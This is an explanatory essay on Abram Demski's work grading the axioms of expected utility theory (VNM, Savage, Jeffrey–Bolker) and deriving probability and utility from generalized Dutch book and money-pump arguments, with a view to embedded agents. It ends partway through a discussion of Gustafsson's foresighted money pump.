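# Abram Demski's "Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory" and coherence for embedded agents

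## The axioms behind expected utility and how Demski graded them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is to maximize expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how good it finds that outcome) by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. For example, a fair coin toss for a prize with utility 10, where losing has utility 0, has an expected utility of 5.

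It is not obvious that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility. A cautious one might give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and many people's beliefs don't come as numbers at all. Most defences of expected utility rest on a representation theorem, so they are only as strong as the theorem's axioms. Such a theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, then some utility function describes them, and in some versions some probabilities do too. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it ever calculates it.

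In a 2017 blog post, the AI researcher Abram Demski graded the axioms behind expected utility. He began with two well-known arguments and noticed that they depend on each other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem (VNM) takes probabilities as given and derives utilities. The Dutch book argument starts from the way an agent bets and derives the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so she spends $1.02 to get $1 back. An agent is exposed to a sure loss of this kind if and only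 if its beliefs break the laws of probability.

The bettor would pay 51 cents because she prices a bet at its payoff times her degree of belief, which is expected utility with money standing in for utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each bet in the set is fair by this calculation. Probability theory and expected utility therefore support each other, but so far neither has independent support. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a work of economic theory, describes the same two derivations, one in each direction, and credits the statistician Leonard Savage with uniting them in 1954.

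### Why the foundations matter for an agent inside its world

Demski wanted to know which parts of expected utility theory would still hold for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea by contrast with a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can keep a complete model of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. An embedded agent has no such clearly defined channel to the world. It is smaller than the world, is made of the same stuff, and can reason about and change itself.

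An agent smaller than the world cannot be logically omniscient, meaning it cannot know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Classical Bayesian agents are logically omniscient by definition. Without logical omniscience, every agent fails the Dutch book test of rationality. Suppose an agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has not worked out some distant digit of pi, so it gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth. A bookie who has computed the digit can sell the agent bets on the nine wrong ones, which are certain to lose. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that only a logically omniscient agent can guard against every Dutch book.

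In 2016, a theory called logical induction addressed this difficulty by weakening the requirement, so that only bets a bookie can find with limited computation count against the agent. Demski hoped to do the same for decision theory as a whole. He first needed a foundation justified as far as possible by arguments like the Dutch book, so he had to find out how much of the existing foundation those arguments already justified.

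### Four axioms for lotteries

The objects of preference in the VNM theorem are lotteries, which yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. The axioms are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with that same probability and C otherwise.
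- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them by its expected value, and that function is unique once the agent has fixed a zero and a unit. Continuity makes it possible to measure an outcome's utility by comparing it with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

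People break Independence more often than the other axioms. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn at random. Most people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery that pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The economist Maurice Allais published this pattern in 1953. By Independence, making the same change to both options should not affect which one people prefer, yet the people who switch do not seem obviously confused.

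### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage set out to derive probabilities and utilities together. He started with states of the world, which the agent does not control, and consequences, which it cares about. An act is a function from states to consequences. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella maps rain to a miserable wet walk and no rain to a comfortable one.

The agent ranks acts, and six axioms constrain the ranking. The first requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. The second, the sure-thing principle, is a relative of Independence. It requires that if two acts have the same consequence in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that consequence is. The third requires the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. The fourth requires that if the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another,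 it would do so whatever the prize. The fifth rules out an agent that is indifferent to everything. The sixth requires that the states can be divided into pieces small enough that an act's consequence on any one piece could be changed, even to a terrible one, without reversing or removing a strict preference.

Savage derived from these axioms a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If someone would rather have a bet that wins her a holiday if it rains than one that wins her the same holiday if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Enough comparisons like this determine her probabilities.

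To achieve this, he needed a very large set of acts. The agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, even the nonsensical ones. For the third axiom to be plausible, a consequence has to include everything relevant to its value, so "I drink lemonade" becomes "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then the agent must also rank an act that results in "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

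The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, with axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, has no separate states, acts and consequences. Everything is a proposition, including "I go for a stroll", and every proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability P and a desirability U. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Let X have probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and let Y have probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The numerator is 2 and the denominator is 0.5, so "X or Y" has desirability 4. This is the value the agent should expect if it learns that one of the two is true but not which one.

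Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the axioms. The preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra, so the agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", even infinitely many at a time, and can always split a proposition into smaller ones. Two conditions are peculiar to this theory. Averaging requires that, when A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks strictly between them if the agent prefers one to the other, and equal to both if it does not. Impartiality applies to two incompatible propositions that the agent values equally. Suppose each is joined with a third proposition that the agent values differently, and the two combinations are equally good. The combinations must then remain equally good when any other proposition replaces the third.

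Impartiality lets an agent test whether two propositions are equally probable. In the example above, joining X to a worthless proposition of probability 0.3 gave a value of 4. Joining X to a worthless proposition of probability 0.1 gives about 6.7, because the worthless part has less weight. So if two worthless propositions give the same value when joined to X, they are equally probable. The axiom guarantees that the test gives the same result whichever third proposition the agent uses in place of X.

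### The three tiers

Demski sorted the axioms by the kind of argument that supports them. In the first tier, an agent that breaks the axiom suffers a bad outcome, as with the Dutch book. In the second, breaking the axiom merely seems wrong. This tier includes the physicist Richard Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from plausible assumptions about belief, without any betting. The third tier holds structural axioms, which are needed for the proof.

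| Axiom | Theory | Demski's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | VNM, Savage, Jeffrey–Bolker | one |
| Averaging | Jeffrey–Bolker | one, tentatively |
| Independence | VNM (Savage's sure-thing principle is similar) | two |
| Completeness | VNM, Savage, Jeffrey–Bolker | three, later two |
| Continuity | VNM, Jeffrey–Bolker (Savage's sixth axiom is similar) | three |
| Impartiality | Jeffrey–Bolker (Savage's fourth axiom is similar) | three |
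| Complete, atomless algebra | Jeffrey–Bolker | three |

The argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose someone who has A prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A. She now has A again and one dollar less, and she would accept the same trades again.

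Demski offered a similar argument for Averaging. If an agent likes "A or B" less than A and less than B, it will pay to move from "A or B" to A, even though one of the two was going to be true anyway. If it instead likes "A or B" more than either, it will pay to hold "A or B", find out which is true, and pay again to return to "A or B". He called the grade provisional until someone made the argument precise.

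Demski was surprised to have seen such an argument for only one of the four VNM axioms, and suspected that Independence had one too. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, yet prefers a lottery over A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. It would pay a penny for the lottery with A, even though it could have the lottery with B for free. If A came up, it would pay another penny to exchange A for B. More generally, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent who breaks any of the VNM axioms will make plainly bad choices in some decision with several stages. Demski predicted that a generalized Dutch book, covering both Dutch books and money pumps, could move most of the second-tier axioms into the first tier.

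Demski gave completeness two different grades in the same post. When discussing VNM, he put it in the third tier because most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. Later, he put Bolker's version in the second tier and gave no reason for the change. The difference matters because an agent that cannot rank two very different goods is irrational under the second grading but merely awkward for the theorem under the first. In the sequel, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he defended the axiom by remarking that the agent has to choose something. That defense works if a preference is just a disposition to choose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers consider a preference to be a judgment that one thing is better than another, and an agent can be forced to choose without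 forming that judgment.

Demski thought the continuity axiom appeals only to people who already expect expected utility to be right. Its defenders point out that although nobody would accept a serious risk of death for $10, people do cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a road carries a tiny risk of death.

Impartiality is the weakest of the axioms, as Jeffrey acknowledged when he wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome points out that its test for equal probability makes sense only if the value of "A or C" is an average weighted by probability, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's fourth axiom has the same problem. So the circularity that Savage had apparently removed in 1954 remains, in a smaller form, in one axiom of each theory. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, listed doing without impartiality among the philosophical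 challenges to his own theorem.

### What happens without the structural axioms

If structural axioms have no real justification, it is natural to drop them and see what is left. Demski looked at two attempts to do this. Zoltan Domotor replaced Bolker's axioms, which are sufficient for the representation but not necessary, with conditions that are both. His theorem covers finite sets of propositions and allows infinite utilities and infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. But all of Domotor's axioms ended up structural. Nearly everything depends on one axiom, which Demski found inscrutable and which restates the condition for a probability and a utility function to exist.

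Richard Bradley's theory includes Savage's and Jeffrey's as special cases. It gathers the structural assumptions in one place by supposing a rich supply of neutral propositions, like coin tosses, that can be used to measure the probability of everything else. Bradley needs a separate assumption to exclude infinitesimals, and Demski observed that one could easily drop this assumption.

An agent that would not accept any chance of death, however small, for any number of $10 bills violates the continuity axiom, but a theory with infinite utilities can describe its preferences. Demski concluded that there was no good reason to rule out infinitesimals. Allowing them modestly generalizes expected utility but does not address logical omniscience.

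### Preferences that leave the probabilities open

Even when every axiom holds, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not guarantee a unique probability function, as Savage's theorem does. The same ranking of propositions can fit different probabilities if the utilities are adjusted to match.

Broome gives a rule for transforming probabilities and utilities together. When the certain proposition has value 0, one can replace each probability P by P(1 + cU) and each utility U by aU/(1 + cU), for any positive a and any c that keeps all the probabilities positive. For two equally likely cases, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth −1, setting a = 1 and c = ½ changes the numbers as follows.

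| Proposition | P | U | New P | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the good case | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| either case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the bad case, or the good case with heads on a fair coin | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| the bad case | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both columns of utilities rank the propositions in the same order, and they would agree on any other proposition built from these. So an observer who knew all of this agent's preferences could not tell whether it thinks the two cases are equally likely or the good one is three times as likely as the bad one.

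In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences reveal its probabilities because it must also rank artificial bets, such as "a prize in the good case, nothing in the bad" against the reverse. If it is indifferent between those, it thinks the cases are equally likely. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow this comparison because a prize can't be moved from one event to another. Preferences still determine unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, or if one adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable. The philosopher James Joyce does not think the theory needs repair without these additions, since he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preference alone should determine what somebody believes.

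Demski took a similar view in a later post, *Probability is real and value is complex*. He drew each event as an arrow, with its probability along the horizontal axis and its probability times its utility along the vertical. Joining two incompatible events means adding their arrows, and an event's utility is the slope of its arrow. Rotating the whole picture a little changes every slope but not their order. In his example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. After the rotation, going left becomes evidence about which world she is in, which it was not before, but her decision stays the same. Demski admitted that this was counterintuitive, but he thought that axioms which exclude it, including Savage's, were cheating. The ambiguity follows from the axioms and not from the way he drew it, so one reader's doubt that it was more than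 a neat mathematical trick seems too quick. A foundation built on preferences over propositions therefore needs something further before it can justify any particular probabilities.

### Which framework has room for the agent

Savage's agent stands outside the states it is uncertain about. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) use this to argue for Jeffrey–Bolker. They propose two requirements for modelling an agent that is part of the physical world. The model must contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself (richness), and nothing the agent thinks impossible (austerity).

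Savage's framework fails both. Acts and states are different kinds of thing, so "I will choose this act" is not an event and the agent can't assign it a probability. The agent must also rank every function from states to consequences, including ones it considers impossible, such as settling a nuclear war by tossing a coin. In Jeffrey–Bolker, the agent's own acts are propositions like any others, and it can leave anything it considers impossible out of its preferences.

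Some recent work has made the same choice for similar reasons. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use Jeffrey–Bolker to model agents that refine their own values, because such agents need probabilities for more detailed versions of their own acts. They suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework, so they may have chosen Jeffrey–Bolker for convenience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the word "embedded" to Bayesian agents that judge an action by conditioning on it, as in Jeffrey's formula.

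Conditioning on one's own acts has a well-known problem. In Broome's example, two twins who think alike must each act nicely or nastily, and each does better by being nasty whatever the other does. Jeffrey's formula nevertheless favours acting nicely, because doing so is good evidence that the other twin will too. Most people think this confuses evidence with cause. Herrmann and colleagues reply, in effect, that one can keep the propositions and work out an act's effects by some causal method instead, because the framework is separate from the decision rule.

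One commenter on their post thought that Savage's theory could satisfy richness with a little stretching, since a "state" need only be whatever combines with an act to produce a consequence. The same commenter noted that Jeffrey–Bolker requires the agent to have a much more structured and theory-laden set of objects than a plain ranking. Another objected that an event can have probability zero without being impossible, and Bolker's algebra has no place for such events. For example, if a physical constant can be any real number, each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them is true.

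A third raised the case of someone who wakes on seven days with no memory of the earlier ones. Each day she must guess which of two envelopes holds money, and the money's location depends on her earlier guesses. No probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" seems to serve her well. The authors answered that "today" needs a precise meaning first, and that richness only covers beliefs the agent actually has. A fourth saw no need for Bolker's theorem, since one could adopt Jeffrey's formula and the laws of probability as axioms. That would make Impartiality unnecessary, but it wouldn't answer Demski's question, because it describes an agent that maximizes expected utility without giving a reason to be one.

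The most serious objection concerns counterfactuals. If the agent is certain that it will not do something, austerity removes that act from the model, and the agent can no longer ask what would have happened if it had. Herrmann and colleagues regard this as a virtue. They interpret "I should have taken the other room" as a lesson about how to choose between similar rooms next time. That may be right for repeated choices, but it is less convincing for a single one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows its own behaviour gets zero divided by zero when it computes the value of an act it will not take. To compare its options in Jeffrey's way, an embedded agent has to remain unsure of what it will do until it acts.

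The move from Savage to Jeffrey also leaves the assumption of logical omniscience in place. Philosophers commonly treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two logically equivalent sentences express one proposition, and the agent must give them the same probability and the same value even if the proof of their equivalence is too long for the agent to read. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein offer the framework only as a useful starting point.

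## The view that avoiding sure loss justifies expected utility

Part of the foundation Demski wanted already existed for lotteries. In *Money pumping* (2009), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took probabilities as given and showed that an agent is open to exploitation only insofar as it departs from the VNM axioms. He distinguished two kinds of money pump. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly the assets and lotteries it began with, less its payments, so the trader can run it repeatedly. Transitive preferences protect an agent from strong pumps. A weak pump returns the agent only to where it would have been without trading, and lotteries may pay out along the way.

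Only agents that satisfy Independence are protected from weak pumps. The agent that paid a penny for the lottery with A, and another to exchange A for B once A came up, fell for a weak pump.

Armstrong first assumed continuity, then found he could do without it by using another form of Independence, which says that if one gamble is better than another with the same odds, it must give something better in at least one of the two cases. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), likewise found money pumps for three of the VNM axioms, but only something close to a money pump for continuity.

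Armstrong's agent already has probabilities. Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (May 2017) set out to derive probabilities and utilities together from avoiding sure loss.

### Propositions, money and contracts

He started with a Boolean algebra of propositions, which can be finite and need not contain any coin tosses. A choice function describes the agent's preferences. Given a set of propositions, it returns the ones the agent would be willing to pick, always at least one, and several if the agent is indifferent between them. The options may overlap, as when someone chooses between being a bank teller and being a feminist bank teller.

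The bookie needs something to trade with, so Demski added money and contracts. Amounts of money come from an ordered field, a number system whose members can be added, subtracted, multiplied, divided and compared. The real numbers are an example, but some ordered fields also contain infinite and infinitesimal numbers. A contract pays a stated sum if a stated proposition is true. A prospect combines a proposition, a sum of money and a collection of contracts. For example, an agent might hold "I go to Cardiff", minus $3, and a contract that pays $1 if it rains. If the agent trades this for a prospect containing "I go to Bangkok", it goes to Bangkok instead.

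The agent must now extend its preferences from propositions to prospects. It can do this however it likes, within certain conditions:

- Its choices stay the same where no money or contracts are involved.
- More money is better, and adding the same sum to every option changes nothing.
- If two options tie, any charge on one of them breaks the tie.
- Every strict preference survives some sufficiently small charge, and a sufficiently large charge overcomes it.
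- The agent values each contract independently of its other contracts and of how much money it has.

Demski wanted these conditions not to restrict the original preferences, since otherwise his assumptions about money would themselves impose rationality requirements. He proved that every choice function can be extended in this way, even one with circular preferences. His construction uses money with infinite and infinitesimal amounts. The agent first compares the infinite sums, then consults its preferences among propositions, and uses finite sums only to break ties. Real-number money would not work for an agent that ranks things by one real-valued quality and uses a second only to break ties, because its ranking has too many levels for real-number prices to distinguish.

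### The bookie's game

The bookie gives the agent a starting prospect and then makes a series of offers. Each offer is a set of prospects that includes the one the agent holds, and the agent chooses one. If the agent is indifferent, the bookie chooses, because an agent that escapes a trap only by luck is still at fault. After the last offer, the bookie tests propositions. Each test adds the proposition or its negation to what the agent holds, and any contracts that the result settles pay out.

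Demski then had to define when an agent should regret how a game went. In the simple case, where the agent's trades changed only its money and contracts, it compares its final prospect with what its starting prospect would have become under the same test results. It regrets the game if the final prospect is no better. For example, if the agent paid $10 for a contract that pays $1 if B is true, and B turns out to be true, it has lost $9. Without the trade, it would have lost nothing.

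This comparison fails if the trades also changed the proposition. Suppose someone who holds "I go on holiday" pays a dollar for "I go on holiday by the sea". Her trade guarantees that a test of whether the holiday is by the sea will come out true, so she cannot complain that she would have had the seaside holiday for free. In such a case, Demski counts regret only if the final prospect is no better than any result the starting prospect could have led to.

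A generalized Dutch book is a bookie's strategy that the agent regrets however the tests come out and that leaves the agent strictly worse off in at least one case. The definition covers both ordinary Dutch books and money pumps, which may need no tests.

### From pairwise choices to probabilities

Demski first proved that choices from larger sets reduce to choices between pairs. Suppose an agent prefers B to A when offered only those two, but picks A when C is also available. The bookie can give it B, offer all three so that it switches to A, and then charge it a little to exchange A for B. The bookie can similarly exploit an agent that passes over an option that nothing else in the set beats.

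The proof of transitivity uses the usual money pump, in which the bookie moves the agent from A to B to C and then charges it to return to A. Only the last preference, for A over C, has to be strict, because the bookie chooses for the agent if it is indifferent at the earlier steps.

Demski sketched an argument for Averaging in his first post, and it now becomes a proof. Let A and B be incompatible, with B at least as good as A. Suppose the agent likes "A or B" more than either. The bookie starts it with B, sells it "A or B" for a small charge, and tests A. The agent ends up with A or B, less the charge, and either outcome is worse than starting with B and keeping it. If the agent likes "A or B" less than either, the bookie charges it to move from "A or B" to A, as in the sketch. Because A is no better than B, the agent would have done better by keeping "A or B".

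This proves only that the value of "A or B" lies between the values of A and B, possibly equal to one of them. Jeffrey's version, in which it lies strictly between them when they differ, follows later, once every possible proposition has a positive probability.

The probability an agent assigns to a proposition is the price at which it values a contract that pays $1 if the proposition is true. If the price were negative, the agent would pay to get rid of a contract that can only bring it money. A contract on a tautology always pays $1, so valuing it at any other price leads to a loss.

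The remaining law is additivity. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and the agent prices a contract on each at $0.30 but a contract on "A or B" at $0.70. It will buy the contract on "A or B" for $0.69 and sell the other two for $0.31 each, since each trade is a cent better than its own price. It pays $0.69 and receives $0.62, and because the contracts' payouts cancel whatever happens, it is sure to lose $0.07.

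| What is true | Contract on "A or B" | Contracts on A and on B | Prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| B | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

If the agent priced "A or B" too low instead, the bookie would reverse every trade.

Demski also derived the law that every proposition that is not a contradiction has a probability above zero, which the usual Dutch book argument does not provide. If the agent priced a contract on such a proposition at zero, it would give the contract away, losing a dollar if the proposition were true and gaining nothing if it were false. This fits the definition of a generalized Dutch book, although it is not a sure loss.

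Philosophers had studied this stricter standard since the 1950s. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Abner Shimony's definition of a bettor who "can at best lose nothing" and loses in at least one possible case. Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna proved in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* that avoiding such bets is equivalent to giving every possibility a positive probability, even in logics with more than two truth values. Hajek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that the requirement is untenable. One difficulty is that real-number probabilities cannot be positive for every exact value of the physical constant, because it has endless possible values and at most n incompatible propositions can have probabilities of 1/n or more. Demski's agent can give each value an infinitesimal probability.

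### The step to expected utility

So far, the agent has values for propositions and prices for contracts, but nothing connects them. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true, that the agent prices contracts on them at $0.50 each, and that it values making A true at $10 and making B true at −$8, compared with leaving the matter open. Under expected utility, leaving it open should be worth half of $10 plus half of −$8, which is $1. But leaving it open is the baseline, so its value is $0.

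The bookie can exploit the difference by starting the agent with the matter open and two contracts, under which the agent pays $10 if A is true and receives $8 if B is true. Either outcome is then worth exactly 0 to the agent. But the agent values the first contract at −$5 and the second at $4, so it values the whole prospect at −$1. It will therefore accept "A is true, and you pay $10.50" instead, which it values at −$0.50, and so swap a certain 0 for a certain −0.50. If the agent had overvalued leaving the matter open, the bookie would have made the opposite trade.

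Demski's published proof uses a different trade, and one step fails. In this example, his bookie would charge the agent to cancel the two contracts, and Demski concludes that the agent is worse off whatever the tests reveal. But if A is true, cancelling has saved the agent $10. The result still holds because the bookie can use the trade described above.

The same reasoning applies to any division of the possibilities: the value of each part times its probability must add up to the value of leaving the matter open. One can divide the possibilities into A, B and neither, or into "A or B" and neither. Comparing the two sums gives Jeffrey's formula:

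P(A or B)U(A or B) = P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B).

For the converse, suppose an agent's preferences among propositions obey this formula and the laws of probability. Suppose also that the agent values a prospect at the utility of the prospect's proposition, plus the money it includes, plus the expected payout of its contracts given that proposition. The agent then accepts a trade only if the expected value does not fall. A generalized Dutch book would leave the agent no better off in any case and worse off in at least one. Every case has a positive probability, so the expected value would fall and the agent would refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the corresponding result for ordinary Dutch books in 1955.

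### What the theorem establishes

Demski concludes that a probability function and a utility function, possibly with infinitesimal or infinite values, represent an agent's preferences among propositions if and only if the agent can extend those preferences to money and contracts without exposing itself to a generalized Dutch book.

The "only if" half needs the further condition that sums of money can come arbitrarily close to the value of each proposition. Demski's proof uses such sums, but his conditions on money do not guarantee that they exist. In his own construction, an agent treats every finite sum as trivial beside its preferences among propositions, and every infinite sum as overwhelming. The bookie cannot write contracts that offset the value of A or B, because no sum is the right size. If this agent obeys Averaging and prices contracts by ordinary positive probabilities, no generalized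 Dutch book works against it, even if its ranking of propositions breaks Impartiality and therefore fits no expected utility formula.

One can always choose a kind of money that matches the values in a transitive ranking, so the extra condition doesn't exclude any particular ranking. But the agent has to accept that everything it cares about has a price. The following assessment of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assumes that it does.

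| Axiom | Its place in the 2017 theorem |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | proved |
| Averaging | proved |
| Impartiality | follows from the representation |
| Completeness | assumed, because the agent must always choose |
| Continuity | dropped |
| Complete, atomless algebra | dropped, since any Boolean algebra will do |

The most striking change is to Impartiality, the weakest of the axioms. Contract prices now replace it as the way to identify which propositions are equally probable.

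Utilities can be infinite or infinitesimal because a bookie can't exploit an agent merely for violating continuity. The agent that refuses every risk of death for $10 bills never accepts a trade that lowers its expected utility, so nobody can money-pump it. To represent such preferences, Demski located each prospect among the possible sums of money and, where it fell into a gap, filled the gap with a surreal number. The surreal numbers are built by filling gaps in this way and include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones. The values are far from unique because they depend on the order in which one fills the gaps.

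The theorem also leaves open which probabilities the agent has, though the agent must have some to avoid sure loss. The preferences of the agent in Broome's transformation fitted a probability of either 0.5 or 0.75 for the good case, so it can price a contract on that case at 50 cents or 75 cents. Either price avoids sure loss if the agent adjusts its utilities to match.

### How much the assumptions about money do

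The proof depends heavily on the condition that contracts have independent values. In the additivity example, the agent must still be willing to sell the contract on B for $0.31 after it has sold the one on A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both, because he might have to walk home. Demski's condition excludes him by assumption. Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, traces this objection to Henry Kyburg and Frederic Schick, though he thinks Dutch book arguments have more value than most of their critics allow.

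If the agent values contracts independently, their prices must also equal their expected payouts. A hundred $1 contracts on A pay the same as one $100 contract on A, so the $100 contract must be worth a hundred times as much as a $1 contract. To extend this to every amount, Demski had to let the agent hold fractional and negative numbers of contracts. He thus derived the pricing rule that the ordinary Dutch book argument assumes. This removed much of the circularity that had troubled him, though his derivation still assumes that values add up.

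People do not treat real money this way. In *Weird Things About Money* (2020), Demski considered an investment with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it all. Somebody who values every dollar equally will stake everything each time and almost certainly be broke within a few rounds. A more cautious investor keeps some money back, and the value she places on a contract depends on how much she already has. Demski also noted that these arguments assume an unlimited bankroll, because an agent with limited funds might be unable to pay for the next trade.

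He answered that utility is, by definition, whatever quantity the arguments work for. A cautious investor can still maximize expected utility if her utility grows more slowly than her wealth. This is a good defence of expected utility, but it means that the money in the theorem is an imaginary good measured in units of utility. Demski had already called money and contracts "totally imaginary objects" in 2017. He thought the important question was whether arguments that use them are compelling, and that it was meaningless to ask whether the assumptions about them were wrong.

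Completeness similarly comes from requiring the agent always to choose. An agent that declined to rank two propositions would have no price for swapping them, and the construction depends on such prices.

Demski was uneasy that he had added conditions on money as he went along to make the proofs work, and he found his definition of regret clunky. He would have preferred to call preferences irrational if other preferences would have done better by the agent's own standards. But a bookie could then reward irrational agents, so all preferences would count as irrational. He wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a significantly different decision theory.

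In a comment on his post, Demski described a version of regret theory by the economist John Quiggin, in which the bookie must keep every earlier offer open. The money pump argument for transitivity then fails, because an agent that has moved from A to B to C can still take A for free. Such an agent may use different utility functions for different sets of options, as long as it uses the same function for sets with the same best achievable outcome. The argument for transitivity therefore depends on a rule that the agent can choose only from the current offers. Demski doubted this rule because it makes the agent forget its earlier choices.

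Demski suggested that the argument may work better for persuading an agent's designer than the agent itself, though he could not say why a designer should care about these hypothetical games. His most promising idea was that coherence might be contagious. If an agent cares about at least one thing roughly independently of everything else, and that thing behaves like money, a bookie can use it to expose incoherence in all the agent's other preferences. On this view, the theorem's force depends on whether the agent has such a thing to trade.

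### How far the result generalizes expected utility

Demski called the theorem the nicest justification he knew of for evidential decision theory, which, like Jeffrey's formula, evaluates an act by conditioning on it. He admitted that the theorem generalized classical theory less than he had hoped, since allowing infinitesimal and infinite values is not a very big change.

Economists had already studied expected utility without continuity. Fishburn, in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), represented such preferences by lists of utilities, where later entries matter only if earlier ones tie. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, required an agent to behave consistently throughout a decision tree and derived a ranking that satisfies Independence, even with infinitesimal probabilities. Demski suspected that others had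 done similar work before him. His contribution was to derive probability and utility together, for propositions that can include the agent's own acts.

The theorem still requires logical omniscience, since the agent must price a contract on any tautology at exactly $1. The bookie also knows which combinations of propositions are impossible. Demski now had the classical foundation he had meant to weaken, but he would not promise another post in the series.

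## The view that imagined bets are the wrong justification

Demski's worry about an agent that forgets its earlier choices applies to money pumps in general, which work best when the agent treats each trade as the only one. At the end of *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he mentioned the natural reply that an agent can stop trading once it notices a pump.

Economists had already described agents that escape exploitation. In regret theory, an agent judges an option partly by comparing it with what the other options would have given it, so its preferences between pairs of options can be circular. But Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, showed that in a general version of the theory nobody can pump such an agent into bankruptcy. Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, showed that a simple requirement against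 manipulation is enough to determine the theory's form for more than two options. Regret theory is the source of the bookie who must keep every earlier offer open. A real exploiter has no reason to keep offers open, so a good defence should also protect the agent when they expire.

### Agents that know the whole game in advance

Foresight looks like such a defence. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines an academic with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the difference in pay is large. In the simplest pump, a corrupt dean lets her swap the full post for the assistant one, then swap that for the associate one, and then charges her $20 to get the full post back.

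If she knows all this in advance, she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would pay to leave the associate post once she held it, so accepting it means getting the full post minus $20. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with something she likes better than what she started with.

Gustafsson responds with a version in which the dean demands the $20 first. If she pays, she keeps the full professorship and the game ends. If she refuses, the dean will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She could keep the full professorship for free by refusing everything. But she knows she would accept the assistant post at the last step, so she would take the associate post at the step before it. Her first choice is therefore between the full post minus $20 and the associate post, and she pays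 the $20.

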